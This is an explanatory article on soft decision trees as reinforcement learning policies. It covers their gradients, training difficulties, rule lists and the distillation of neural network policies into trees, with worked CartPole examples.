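# Soft and differentiable decision trees as reinforcement learning policies

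## Decision trees, policies and the obstacle to training trees by gradient descent

In a soft decision tree, each node sends an input down both of its branches, with learned probabilities, instead of choosing one. Papers also call it a differentiable decision tree, because a small change in its parameters makes a small change in its output. Gradient descent, the step-by-step error correction that trains neural networks, can therefore adjust the whole tree at once. In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward, such a tree can serve as the policy, the rule that picks an action in each state.

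Researchers want to use trees as policies mainly because people can read an ordinary tree. A neural network policy holds thousands or millions of numbers, and Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, argue that human operators in fields such as healthcare and aviation must be able to follow a procedure step by step. They name a 1999 model by Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko, built for classification and regression, as one of the first soft trees, and describe their own work as the first to train one online, while the agent is acting. Soft trees are hard to read, though, so researchers often convert them into ordinary trees after training. Vos and Verwer (2024), in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, warn that the converted tree can perform much worse than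 the soft one. The central question about these policies is whether training can avoid that loss, and it arises because ordinary trees are hard to train on reward.

### States, actions and return in CartPole

CartPole is the usual first example in reinforcement learning. A cart with a pole hinged on top runs on a frictionless track, and the agent (the program that acts) has to keep the pole upright by pushing the cart. The rules of the common version are on the *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, an open library of test environments that succeeded OpenAI Gym. At every step the agent receives the state, made up of four features: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. It then takes one of two actions, pushing the cart left or right with a fixed force. Each step earns a reward of 1. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves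 more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps.

The return is the total reward the agent collects in one episode. In CartPole it equals the number of steps the pole stays up, up to a maximum of 500. Gymnasium sets a reward threshold of 475 for the task, but *Encoding Human Domain Knowledge to Warm Start Reinforcement Learning* (Silva and Gombolay, 2019) counts it as solved only at 500.

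A policy may name one action for each state or give each action a probability. The second form is useful during training because the agent can learn what an action leads to only by trying it, and a policy that pushes left with probability 0.7 still pushes right some of the time. Formally, the task is a Markov decision process, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, the rewards and a discount factor γ. The agent does not know the transition probabilities in advance. The discount factor makes later rewards count for less during training. With the typical value of 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% of its full value. Papers normally report scores as undiscounted totals.

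### LunarLander and the StarCraft II mini-game

LunarLander is one of two harder tasks that recur in work on soft trees. The agent must land a small craft on a pad. The state has eight features (horizontal and vertical position, the two velocities, angle, angular velocity, and whether each leg touches the ground), and the four actions are to fire the left, right or main engine or do nothing. According to Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander* page, the reward increases as the craft gets closer to the pad and slows down, and decreases as it tilts. Each leg on the ground adds 10 points, and each frame of firing the main engine subtracts 0.3 points. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode counts as a solution if it scores at least 200 points, so an agent with a clearly positive average may still be some way from mastering the task.

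The third task, FindAndDefeatZerglings, is one of seven mini-games that Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released for the strategy game StarCraft II (*StarCraft II*, 2017). The agent starts with three marines and explores a partly hidden map to find and kill small enemy creatures. Through the full interface, where the agent works from image layers and has to move the camera, random play averaged 4 points, a novice human 46 and a professional grandmaster 61. A neural network agent in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zambaldi and colleagues, 2018) later averaged 62.

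Those figures can't be compared with results for soft trees, because the papers on soft trees use a much reduced version of the game. Silva and Gombolay replace the images with 37 numbers: the position, health and weapon cooldown of the three marines and the five nearest visible enemies, plus a flag for each enemy's type. Each marine runs its own copy of the policy, which has ten actions: four moves, five attacks and doing nothing. The agent gains 1 point for each kill and loses 1 for each marine lost, and the game has a three-minute limit. An agent that loses all its marines without a kill therefore scores −3. Silva and colleagues report a best average score of 11.3 in their reduced version, which is comparable only with the scores of other agents under the same rules.

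### How reward changes the parameters

A policy-gradient method adjusts the policy directly. The agent plays for a while with its current parameters, written θ, and records each state, action and reward. For every action it then estimates the advantage $A_t$, the amount by which the outcome beat what the agent could have expected from that state. A second model, the value function or critic, supplies the expectation. The parameters then move by

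$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \sum_t A_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

where $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took and α, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Actions with a positive advantage become more likely, and those with a negative one less likely.

The usual method of this family is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which John Schulman and colleagues published in 2017. It limits how far one batch of experience can move the policy. PPO computes the ratio $R_t$ between the new and the old probability of the action taken, and maximizes the average of

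$$\min\big(R_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(R_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big),$$

with ε typically at 0.2. Suppose the policy pushed left with probability 0.5 and the push turned out well. The objective rises as that probability climbs to 0.6 and is flat from there on, so nothing in this term rewards a larger change. If the push turned out badly, the same limit applies at 0.4.

Q-learning takes a less direct route. It estimates a value $Q(s,a)$, the discounted return that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. The policy then consists in choosing the action with the highest value. After each step the method corrects the old estimate by means of the reward and the best estimate for the next state $s'$:

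$$\Delta\theta = \alpha \big( r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_\theta(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a) \big) \nabla_\theta Q_\theta(s,a).$$

If the current estimate for pushing left in CartPole is 40, the push earns a reward of 1, and the highest estimate in the next state is 41, then the target is 1 + 0.99 × 41 = 41.59. The update raises the current estimate by a fraction of the 1.59 difference. A deep Q-network is a neural network that computes these estimates.

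Vos and Verwer give a reason to prefer policy gradients over Q-learning for trees. Q-learning has to learn accurate values across the whole state space, including states that a competent policy never enters, whereas a policy gradient improves the policy only in the states it reaches. This matters for a tree with few leaves because its capacity is limited. But both methods update a parameter by multiplying a measure of success by the gradient of the model's output, so a parameter whose gradient is zero does not change, however large the reward.

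### Crisp trees and their two kinds of split

A crisp tree is an ordinary decision tree, in which each input follows exactly one path. The path starts at the topmost node, the root, and ends at a leaf, which holds an action. Each decision node along the path tests the state and passes it to one of two children. The depth of the tree is the number of tests on its longest path, and a tree of depth d has at most $2^d$ leaves. The tree below has depth two and plays CartPole. Its thresholds are illustrative, but it has the same structure as a four-leaf tree that Vos and Verwer trained, which balanced the pole successfully.

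- Root: is the pole's angular velocity above 0, so that the pole is turning to the right?
  - If yes: is the pole's angle above −0.05 radians? If yes, push right; if no, push left.
  - If no: is the pole's angle above 0.05 radians? If yes, push right; if no, push left.

Take a state in which the pole leans slightly to the right, at 0.03 radians, and is turning to the left at 0.20 radians per second. The first test fails, the test against 0.05 fails as well, and the cart goes left, which slows the pole's swing. In the notation of Silva and colleagues, a node η computes

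$$T_\eta(x) = \mu_\eta(x)\, T_{\text{left}}(x) + (1-\mu_\eta(x))\, T_{\text{right}}(x), \qquad \mu_\eta(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x_{j} > \phi \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $x_j$ is the feature that the node tests and φ its threshold. Since μ is either 1 or 0, one of the two terms always drops out.

Every test in the example is an axis-aligned split, which compares one feature with one threshold, so its boundary runs parallel to one of the axes in a plot of the features. An oblique split compares a weighted sum of several features with a threshold, for instance "angle plus 0.25 times angular velocity is above 0". In the state just described, the sum is 0.03 − 0.05 = −0.02, so the cart again goes left. The boundary of this oblique split is a slanted line in the plane of angle and angular velocity, which the axis-aligned tree can only approximate with a staircase. Oblique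 trees can therefore be smaller, but each test is harder to understand because a person has to add up quantities in different units, up to eight of them in LunarLander.

A tree's size also affects how easy it is to read. Vos and Verwer came close to the best possible return on CartPole with four leaves, but they needed at least 64 on a harder variant in which the pole starts out hanging down. They concede that even a tree limited to 32 leaves for that variant may be too large for anyone to interpret completely.

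### Why the gradient vanishes

In the earlier example, the node's threshold is 0.05 and the state's angle is 0.03. Moving the threshold to 0.049 or 0.2 leaves the action unchanged, but moving it below 0.03 flips the action from left to right. The node's output is therefore a step function of the threshold, with a derivative of zero on both sides of the jump and no derivative at the jump. More data do not help, because a thousand recorded states produce a thousand jumps with flat stretches between them, and the derivative is still zero almost everywhere. The entry for φ in both update formulas above is then zero, so the threshold does not change.

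This happens even though the threshold affects the return, since a badly placed one makes the pole fall sooner. Both formulas can account for that effect only through the derivative of the tree's output, which does not reflect it. Leaves avoid this problem if they hold probabilities instead of a single action. The output then varies smoothly with the probabilities, so gradient descent can tune them as long as the tests above stay fixed. According to Vos and Verwer, Amarildo Likmeta and colleagues did this for autonomous driving in 2020, using tests taken from expert knowledge.

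The choice of feature is a second obstacle. Each node in an axis-aligned tree tests a single feature, such as the pole's angle or the cart's velocity, so a small gradient step cannot move it partway from one feature to another. Trying every combination quickly becomes impractical as the tree grows. A full tree of depth five has 31 decision nodes, so with CartPole's four features there are $4^{31}$, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$, ways to assign features to nodes, even before choosing thresholds. Changing a test near the root can also alter the policy for many states at once, because it sends them into different subtrees. This is a problem for methods like PPO, which rely on many small changes to the policy.

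### Why refitting the tree is a poor substitute

In supervised learning, where the right answers are known, decision trees can be trained without gradients. The standard algorithms, which go back to work by Leo Breiman and colleagues in 1984, start with a fixed table of examples and their answers. They search for the feature and threshold that best separate the answers, then repeat the search within each of the two resulting groups. An agent could use the same method to fit a new tree after every round of play and replace the old one.

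The table of records changes as the policy improves. In CartPole, an early policy produces short episodes in which the pole tilts steeply. A better policy keeps the pole almost upright, so its records contain few near-falls, and a tree fitted only to those records may not choose a sensible action when the pole does tip. Silva and colleagues object that relearning the tree from scratch as the records change is inefficient on realistic problems and is not guaranteed to converge. Other researchers have grown a single tree during training by adding one split at a time, but these greedy methods cannot revise earlier splits, so early mistakes remain in the tree.

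Refitting can nevertheless work on small problems. Vos and Verwer's method nudges the old tree's action probabilities in the direction of the policy gradient, fits a new tree to the nudged values, and keeps the new tree only if it improves the objective. On CartPole, their trees averaged a return of 493.75, about the same as the 492.62 of a neural network trained with PPO. A neural network retains earlier experience in its parameters, but a new tree learns only from the current batch, so each batch must be large enough to cover what the old tree had learned. They used 10,000 steps per batch, equal to twenty full-length CartPole episodes, and found that 50,000 could help on more complex tasks. The complete run took about 15 million steps, compared with 10 million for the networks.

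Gradient descent would avoid these large batches if the tests inside the tree had useful derivatives. The straight-through estimator supplies them by keeping the hard test when the tree acts and substituting a smooth function only when computing the gradient. Soft trees replace the hard test itself with a smooth curve, so gradient descent can adjust the thresholds and feature weights to increase reward.

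## How a soft tree turns a state into an action and learns from its errors

The smooth curve is nearly always the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, an S-shaped function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. A node of a soft tree computes a weighted sum of the state's features, subtracts a threshold, multiplies the difference by a steepness factor and passes the result through the sigmoid:

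$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(w \cdot x - b)\big).$$

Here x is the state, w holds one weight per feature, b is the threshold and β is the steepness. The node sends the state to its right child with probability p and to its left child with probability 1 − p. Some papers, including the one by Silva and colleagues, swap left and right, which changes only the labels.

The oblique test from the CartPole example, "angle plus 0.25 times angular velocity is above 0", shows what steepness does. In that example's state, the weighted sum was −0.02, just below the threshold. With a steepness of 1, p is 0.495, so the node hardly distinguishes this state from one on the other side. A steepness of 50 gives 0.27, and a steepness of 500 gives about 0.00005, which is effectively crisp. Medina-Chico, Suárez and Lutsko (2001), in *Backpropagation in Decision Trees for Regression*, describe the soft threshold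 as a "splitting band" within which inputs go both ways to a significant degree, while inputs outside it go almost entirely one way. At a steepness of 50, p rises from 5% to 95% as the weighted sum goes from −0.06 to 0.06. Scaling up the weights and threshold together has the same effect as increasing the steepness, so a node can become nearly crisp during training even if β stays fixed.

The idea goes back to Suárez and Lutsko (1999), in *Globally optimal fuzzy decision trees for classification and regression*. They let a standard algorithm grow an ordinary tree, laid soft splits over its skeleton and then tuned all the splits together. Most later work uses the form of Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, who fix the depth in advance, give the tree every node that this depth allows, and train all its parameters at once. Each leaf holds one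 adjustable score $u_a$ for each possible answer a, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

$$Q_a = \frac{e^{u_a}}{\sum_{a'} e^{u_{a'}}}.$$

When the tree is a policy, the leaves' answers are actions. The state affects how much weight each leaf gets but not what the leaf contains. Frosst and Hinton therefore call their model a "hierarchical mixture of bigots", a play on the 1994 "mixture of experts", in which each expert looks at the input. *SkillTree* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same kind of tree to choose among a robot's skills, and *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (Moayyedi and Yang, 2026) uses it to schedule bridge repairs.

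### From branch probabilities to an action

A state reaches every leaf of a soft tree, but with different probabilities. The path probability $P^\ell(x)$ of a leaf ℓ is the product of the branch probabilities on the way to it from the root. The policy's probability for an action is the average of what the leaves give that action, weighted by path probability:

$$\pi(a \mid x) = \sum_\ell P^\ell(x)\, Q^\ell_a .$$

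Suppose a CartPole tree of depth two receives a state. For that state, the probability of taking the right branch is 0.8 at the root, 0.3 at the root's left child and 0.6 at the root's right child. The four leaves, from left to right, give "push right" probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9.

| Path from the root | Path probability | "Push right" in the leaf | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, left | 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 | 0.1 | 0.014 |
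| left, right | 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.036 |
| right, left | 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 | 0.3 | 0.096 |
| right, right | 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 | 0.9 | 0.432 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.578 |

The agent pushes right with probability 0.578 and left with probability 0.422. Calculating upwards from the leaves gives the same result. The left subtree alone would push right with probability 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.25, and the right subtree with probability 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.66. The root combines them to give 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.66 = 0.578. Both methods require evaluating the whole tree, whereas a crisp tree needs only the tests on one path. The difference is small at depth two, but at depth four it is 15 tests against four.

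### How an error reaches the tests

The upward calculation also shows how the root learns. Write z for the root's value before the sigmoid, β(w·x − b), and $V_L$ and $V_R$ for the outputs of its two subtrees. The policy's output is $(1-p)V_L + pV_R$, and neither subtree depends on the root's test. The derivative of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z} = p(1-p)(V_R - V_L) = 0.8 \times 0.2 \times (0.66 - 0.25) = 0.0656.$$

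A direct calculation confirms the figure. Raising z by 0.1 increases p from 0.8 to 0.816 and the probability of pushing right from 0.578 to 0.584.

The chain rule extends the gradient from z to the parameters, using the derivative of z, which is β times the feature's value for each weight and −β for the threshold. The policy gradient uses the logarithm of the action's probability, so the derivative of that probability with respect to z is divided by the probability itself, and 0.0656 / 0.578 is about 0.113. If the agent pushed right and did better than expected, the update therefore raises z, partly by lowering the threshold. Similar states will then go more often to the right subtree, which favours pushing right.

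A node further down affects the output only to the extent that the state reaches it, so its gradient has one more factor, the path probability $P_i$ of the node itself:

$$\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial z_i} = P_i \; p_i(1-p_i)\,(V_{R,i} - V_{L,i}).$$

Medina-Chico and colleagues give the same product for trees that predict numbers. In the example, the product is 0.8 × 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.115 for the root's right child and 0.2 × 0.21 × 0.5 = 0.021 for the left child. The derivative of the output with respect to a leaf's "push right" probability is the leaf's path probability.

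### Where learning stalls

The gradient of a test is a product, so it vanishes when any factor does. One factor is p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5, where it equals 0.25. It falls to 0.16 at p = 0.8, to 0.001 at p = 0.999 and to zero in a crisp node, where p is 0 or 1. This saturation is harmful when a node starts sending everything to one side early in training, but not when the node already separates the states well. Frosst and Hinton found that their trees got stuck on plateaus where one or more nodes gave almost all the probability to one subtree and left the other unused.

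Steepness therefore affects how well a soft tree learns, as Moayyedi and Yang found in a preliminary classification experiment. They trained trees with 63 tests to sort points with two features into four classes. With the steepness fixed at 1, the soft tree classified 90.35% of the test points correctly. At 0.01, accuracy fell to 46.9% because the sigmoid was so flat that the gradients were close to zero. At 100, it was 77.55%, which they attributed to unstable gradients, since the splitting band is then so narrow that few points fall inside it, and those few produce large changes. Raising the steepness gradually from 1 to 100 during training gave the best result, 91.85%, but starting the rise from 0.01 gave only 80.7%. The right starting value depends on the scale of the features, which was a few units in this experiment, and the same is true of the state's features when the tree is a policy.

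The difference $V_R - V_L$ can also be zero if the two subtrees below a node give the same answer. One obvious way to deepen a trained tree causes this. Each leaf is replaced by a node with p = 0.5 and two copies of the old leaf, so the tree's output stays the same. Temel (2026), in *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier*, proved that the new level never learns. Each new test has a gradient of exactly zero, and its two leaves receive identical gradients, so they remain copies. On seven datasets with four to eleven classes, trees that Temel grew this way were on average 40.2 percentage points less accurate than trees of the same depth that had all their levels from the start. On 13 datasets with two classes, there was no loss of accuracy, because the starting tree's two leaves were already enough.

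The remedy is to add a small random difference between the new leaves. In Temel's tests on three datasets, changing the size of this difference tenfold moved the average accuracy by at most 0.4 points. These results are for classification, but the proof holds whenever the loss depends on the tree through its weighted output, so it also applies to a policy that learns from reward.

Rarely reached leaves learn slowly because they get little of the learning signal. In the example, the leaf with a path probability of 0.06 gets one eighth of the signal that goes to the leaf with 0.48. This is partly appropriate, since a leaf that contributed little to an action should get little of the credit. But the average path probability halves with every level, from 1/4 at depth two to 1/128 at depth seven, and some leaves fall well below the average. A leaf that handles near-falls in CartPole gets even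 less signal once the policy is competent, because near-falls become rare. According to Frosst and Hinton, the lower nodes also get so little of the data that a soft tree starts to overfit with fewer parameters than a neural network does.

### The penalty on lopsided splits

To keep their trees off the plateaus, Frosst and Hinton added a term to the training objective that penalizes a node for neglecting one of its subtrees. For each node i they compute the average probability of going right over a batch of inputs, counting each input in proportion to its probability of reaching the node:

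$$m_i = \frac{\sum_x P^i(x)\, p_i(x)}{\sum_x P^i(x)}.$$

The node's penalty is then

$$-\lambda \left( \tfrac{1}{2}\log m_i + \tfrac{1}{2}\log(1-m_i) \right),$$

where λ sets the strength. The penalty is lowest, at 0.69λ, when the node splits its inputs evenly. It rises to 0.92λ for an 80–20 split and to 2.31λ for a 99–1 split. Only the average counts, so a node may send half its inputs firmly left and the other half firmly right without paying anything extra.

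The penalty works on a saturated node because it uses a logarithm. If a node treats all its inputs alike, so that $m_i = p_i$, the derivative of the penalty with respect to z is λ(p − 0.5), because the logarithm's derivative cancels the sigmoid's factor p(1 − p). At p = 0.999 the penalty's gradient is still almost 0.5λ, while the gradient from the tree's errors has shrunk to about a thousandth of the difference between the subtrees.

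Frosst and Hinton halve the strength of the penalty with each level down the tree. An even split is a reasonable default near the root, where all kinds of input arrive. A node just above the leaves may receive only two kinds, in unequal numbers, and an even split would send some of them to the wrong leaf. The average $m_i$ is also less reliable lower down, because only a small fraction of each batch gets there, so they use a running average whose window grows exponentially with depth. They report much better test accuracy with both adjustments but don't give figures for the trees without them.

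Their tasks were classification tasks, and even splits are harder to justify in a policy. A CartPole node that checks whether the cart is about to leave the track should send nearly every state that a good policy visits down the same branch. The penalty would push the node's threshold towards the middle of the track, where the test is less useful.

### Averaging the leaves or taking the most probable path

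So far the output has been an average over all leaves. The alternative is to use only the distribution of the leaf with the highest path probability. In the example, this is the rightmost leaf, with a path probability of 0.48, and the agent would push right with probability 0.9 instead of 0.578. The preferred action is the same, but an agent that samples its actions would push right much more often.

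Averaging the leaves and using only the most probable leaf can also give different preferred actions. If the rightmost leaf gave "push right" a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.9, the average would drop to 0.434 and favour pushing left, while the most probable leaf would still favour pushing right. The preferred actions are most likely to differ when no leaf has much more than half of the total probability.

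Frosst and Hinton found averaging over the leaves marginally more accurate, but they used the most probable leaf because it is easier to explain. Their tree for recognizing handwritten digits had a depth of eight, so explaining one answer involves eight tests if it comes from a single leaf and all 255 if it comes from the average. In *CDT*, Ding, Hernandez-Leal and colleagues (2020) also use the most probable leaf, accepting that their policies may be slightly less accurate. *POETREE* (2022), a policy that imitates doctors' recorded decisions, takes its answer from the most probable leaf as well.

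Training normally still uses the average over the leaves, because the choice of a single leaf changes abruptly and has no useful gradient. This mismatch matters less when the trained tree is less soft. Ding and colleagues trained depth-five trees to imitate a hand-written LunarLander controller and found that most nodes on the most probable path had branch probabilities close to 1. One leaf then holds nearly all the weight, so the average is nearly the same as the output of that leaf alone.

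Following the more likely branch at each node can miss the most probable leaf. Suppose the root goes right with probability 0.55, its right child goes each way with probability 0.5, and its left child goes right with probability 0.9. The more likely branch at the root leads to two leaves with path probabilities of 0.275 each, but the most probable leaf is under the left child, at 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. A crisp tree with the same weights and thresholds always takes the more likely branch, which is one way hardening the nodes can change an action.

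### Counting the parameters

A tree of depth d has $2^d - 1$ tests and $2^d$ leaves. With R features and O actions, each test holds R weights and a threshold, and each leaf holds O scores, so Ding and colleagues count

$$N = (R+1)(2^d - 1) + O \cdot 2^d$$

parameters, leaving out any separate steepness. With CartPole's four features and two actions, a tree of depth two has 5 × 3 + 2 × 4 = 23. With LunarLander's eight and four, a tree of depth four has 9 × 15 + 4 × 16 = 199.

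| Depth | CartPole | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23 | 43 |
| 3 | 51 | 95 |
| 4 | 107 | 199 |
| 5 | 219 | 407 |
| 6 | 443 | 823 |
| 7 | 891 | 1,655 |

Each extra level doubles the number of parameters and adds R + 1, but these models are still small. When Ding and colleagues trained policies on reward, they used soft trees of depth three for CartPole and four for LunarLander. The neural networks they used for comparison had at least six times as many parameters.

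The total number of parameters is a poor measure of how readable a tree is, though. Of the 199 numbers in the depth-four LunarLander tree, 135 belong to the tests, and a person who follows a single path has to compute four sums of eight terms each. A deep tree isn't always necessary. Silva and colleagues tried trees with two to 32 leaves on CartPole, and the best had two. That tree has one oblique test and, by the formula above, nine parameters.

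### Rule lists

Silva and colleagues also trained a lopsided kind of soft tree, the rule list. One branch of every test leads straight to a leaf and the other leads to the next test, so the policy reads as "if this, do A; otherwise, if that, do B", and so on to a default action at the end. If $p_k$ is the probability that rule k applies when the state gets that far, the path probability of its leaf is

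$$P_k = p_k \prod_{j<k} (1-p_j).$$

A list of n rules has n tests and n + 1 leaves. Three rules for CartPole therefore need the same 23 parameters as a tree of depth two, but each further rule adds one test and one leaf, while each further level of a tree roughly doubles the total. The disadvantage is that later rules have longer paths. If every rule applies half the time, the leaf of the fourth rule has a path probability of 1/16 and that of the sixteenth has 1/65,536, so training hardly changes the rules near the end.

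The soft rule lists nevertheless did about as well as the balanced trees. Both scored the full 500 in CartPole when Silva and colleagues compared the best size of each. In LunarLander, a list of 16 rules averaged 84.5 and a tree with 32 leaves averaged 97.9, with spreads of 13.6 and 10.5, so the gap is hardly meaningful. By the count above, the list has 212 parameters and the tree has 407. In the reduced StarCraft II game, a list of eight rules clearly beat a tree with eight leaves, 11.3 to 6.6. However, some rules in a long list can be useless. After Silva and colleagues made their LunarLander list crisp, many of its rules could never apply because earlier ones caught every state that would have satisfied them.

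## Copying a trained network into a soft tree

A soft tree can learn a policy through distillation, without any reward signal of its own. A neural network first learns the task, and the tree then learns to reproduce the network's choices. The network, called the teacher, provides a target for every state, so training the tree is ordinary supervised learning. Frosst and Hinton wanted the tree to replace the network, so that anyone reading the tree would see the actual decision rule. Other researchers still use the network to make decisions and use the tree to explain them. Their trees must also choose the same actions as the network, which a high return does not guarantee.

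### From recorded play to a fitted tree

The teacher first plays episodes while a program records every state and the teacher's probability for each action. A network trained with PPO outputs these probabilities directly, but a deep Q-network outputs values, so researchers either record only the highest-valued action or turn the values into probabilities with softmax. Gradient descent then adjusts the tree's weights, thresholds and leaf scores so that its outputs match the records as closely as possible. Finally, researchers run the tree without the teacher and use its return to judge whether the copy works.

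Let $T_a$ be the teacher's probability for action a in a recorded state x. The tree's loss for that state is

$$L(x) = -\sum_\ell P^\ell(x) \sum_a T_a \log Q^\ell_a .$$

The inner sum, with the minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the teacher's distribution and that of one leaf, which grows as the two distributions move apart. The outer sum averages the leaves' cross-entropies by path probability. Frosst and Hinton train on the logarithm of this quantity, but their printed formula misplaces the minus sign and so takes the logarithm of a negative number. Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020) correctly put the sign inside the logarithm in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*. Taking the logarithm divides each state's gradient by that state's loss, so states the tree already matches well get relatively more weight.

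In the depth-two CartPole tree from the previous section, the leaves push right with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.9. If the teacher pushes right with probability 0.9, the leaves' cross-entropies are 2.08, 0.55, 1.12 and 0.33. Weighted by the path probabilities of 0.14, 0.06, 0.32 and 0.48, they average to a loss of 0.84. Gradient descent can lower this loss by changing the action probabilities in the first three leaves or by changing the tests to shift weight to the fourth leaf, which already agrees with the teacher. With all the weight there, the loss would be 0.33, the lowest possible value.

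A loss that compared the teacher with the tree's averaged output, which is 0.578 for "push right", would be only 0.58. Frosst and Hinton's loss scores each leaf separately, so it penalizes a tree whose leaves disagree even when their average is close to the teacher's output. This favours trees that send each state mostly to one leaf, which suits Frosst and Hinton's choice to answer from the most probable leaf.

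Frosst and Hinton tested the method on classification. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, a soft tree of depth eight reached 94.45% accuracy when trained on the correct labels alone, while a convolutional network reached 99.21%. Training the tree on a mixture of the correct labels and the network's predictions raised its accuracy to 96.76%, about halfway between those two results. On Connect 4 positions, where the task is to predict the game's outcome, distillation raised accuracy from 78.63% to 80.60%. On a dataset of letters described by numerical features, it raised accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, closing only a sixth of the gap to the teacher, a group of networks that scored 95.9%.

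The usual explanation for these gains is that a teacher's probabilities contain more information than labels. A label identifies an image as a 3, while the probabilities also show that this 3 looks somewhat like an 8. In a policy, probabilities of 0.5 for each of two actions show that the choice hardly matters in that state, while a probability of 0.99 for one action shows that it probably does. Distillation also eases the shortage of data at the tree's lower nodes because, as Frosst and Hinton point out, a network can label any amount of unlabelled data. In reinforcement learning, the teacher can also generate more data by continuing to act in the environment.

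### When the copy leaves the teacher's states

A wrong action in CartPole affects the next state, whereas a wrong answer about one digit has no effect on the next image. A good teacher's records contain few near-falls, so a copy trained on them may well make another mistake once its earlier mistakes have let the pole lean.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural-to-Tree Policy Distillation with Policy Improvement Criterion*, cite a worst-case bound on the damage, which Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved in 2010. Suppose the copy disagrees with the teacher in a fraction ε of the states that the teacher visits, and let J be a policy's expected total cost over an episode of T steps, where each step costs at most 1. Then

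$$J(\text{copy}) \le J(\text{teacher}) + T^2 \epsilon .$$

The square appears because the first mistake can happen at any of T steps and can spoil up to T steps afterwards. In a CartPole episode of 500 steps, an error rate of 0.1% could lose up to 250 steps of reward, half the maximum return. If each mistake affected only the step on which it happened, the expected loss would be half a step.

On real tasks, imperfect imitation can reduce the return much less than the bound allows. Ding and colleagues trained soft trees of depth two to imitate a hand-written controller on CartPole. The trees chose the controller's action 94.1% of the time and still scored the full 500, presumably because a wrong push is easy to correct on the next step. On LunarLander, soft trees of depth four had a fidelity of 85.4% and an average return of 58.2, while those of depth five had a fidelity of 87.6% and an average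 return of 191.3. The returns vary widely, with spreads of 246.1 and 143.8 respectively, but a small difference in fidelity can go with a large difference in return.

The standard remedy is DAgger (Ross and colleagues, 2011). The copy plays, the teacher supplies the action it would have taken in each state the copy reached, and the next copy learns from all the records so far. After several rounds, the records also cover the states that the copy's mistakes lead to. VIPER (Bastani and colleagues, 2018) also weights each state by how much the teacher's value estimates differ between actions, so that the tree concentrates on states where the choice of action matters most. The benefit of these weights is uncertain. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024) compared trees of equal size on classic control tasks and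 the Atari game Pong, and found about the same performance with and without the weights.

Li and colleagues object that the extra states, some of which the teacher may never encounter, influence the tree's structure and can make it a less accurate account of what the teacher does. Their method trains only on the teacher's records and replaces the count of disagreements with the teacher's advantage estimates, which penalizes disastrous actions more than harmless ones. It preserved more of the teacher's return than plain copying on several control tasks, a fighting game and a driving simulator. But fitting the advantages takes a larger tree, and for small trees they had to add a penalty on disagreement back into the objective.

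DAgger, VIPER and the method of Li and colleagues originally used crisp trees or other models, but collecting extra states works the same way for a soft tree. A soft tree is also easier to update with new records, because gradient descent can continue from the current parameters, while the standard algorithms for crisp trees start again from the root.

### Filters and rules in a Mario game

Coppens, Efthymiadis and colleagues (2019), in *Distilling Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies in Soft Decision Trees*, applied the method to a policy network for the Mario AI benchmark, a platform game. They distilled the network into soft trees of predetermined depth and then examined the filters, the sets of weights the nodes use to test the input. The filters showed which input features led to which distributions over actions. Co-author Nowé (2025), in the slides *When RL and Control meet*, describes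 the result as a way to find the important regions of the state. Coppens and colleagues claim only "preliminary steps" towards interpreting the policy.

A filter of this kind shows which parts of the input a node's decision depends on, but not what those parts must contain. Coppens, Steckelmacher and colleagues (2021) draw this contrast with the earlier soft trees in *Synthesising Reinforcement Learning Policies through Set-Valued Inductive Rule Learning*. On the same benchmark, they distilled a network into if-then rules that specify the contents of particular squares around Mario. The agent's input was a 10-by-10 grid of these squares, each with one of 24 values for empty space, bricks, enemies and coins. The network received this grid as 2,400 zeros and ones, so a soft node with the same input would have 2,400 weights, whereas a rule refers to only a few squares.

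The 2021 method also uses the teacher's probabilities differently. For each recorded state, it accepts every action whose probability is at least 90% of the highest one, and the rule learner can pick whichever makes the rules simpler. Coppens and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that has to reach the top right corner of a 20-by-20 grid. In most squares, going up and going right are equally good. If the records list one of the two at random, the learner has to fit a random pattern and produces a long list of rules. When either action is accepted, two rules are enough: go right until the last column, then go up. A soft tree can represent the tie by putting 0.5 and 0.5 in a leaf, but the loss then trains it to reproduce the tie instead of using it to make the tree smaller.

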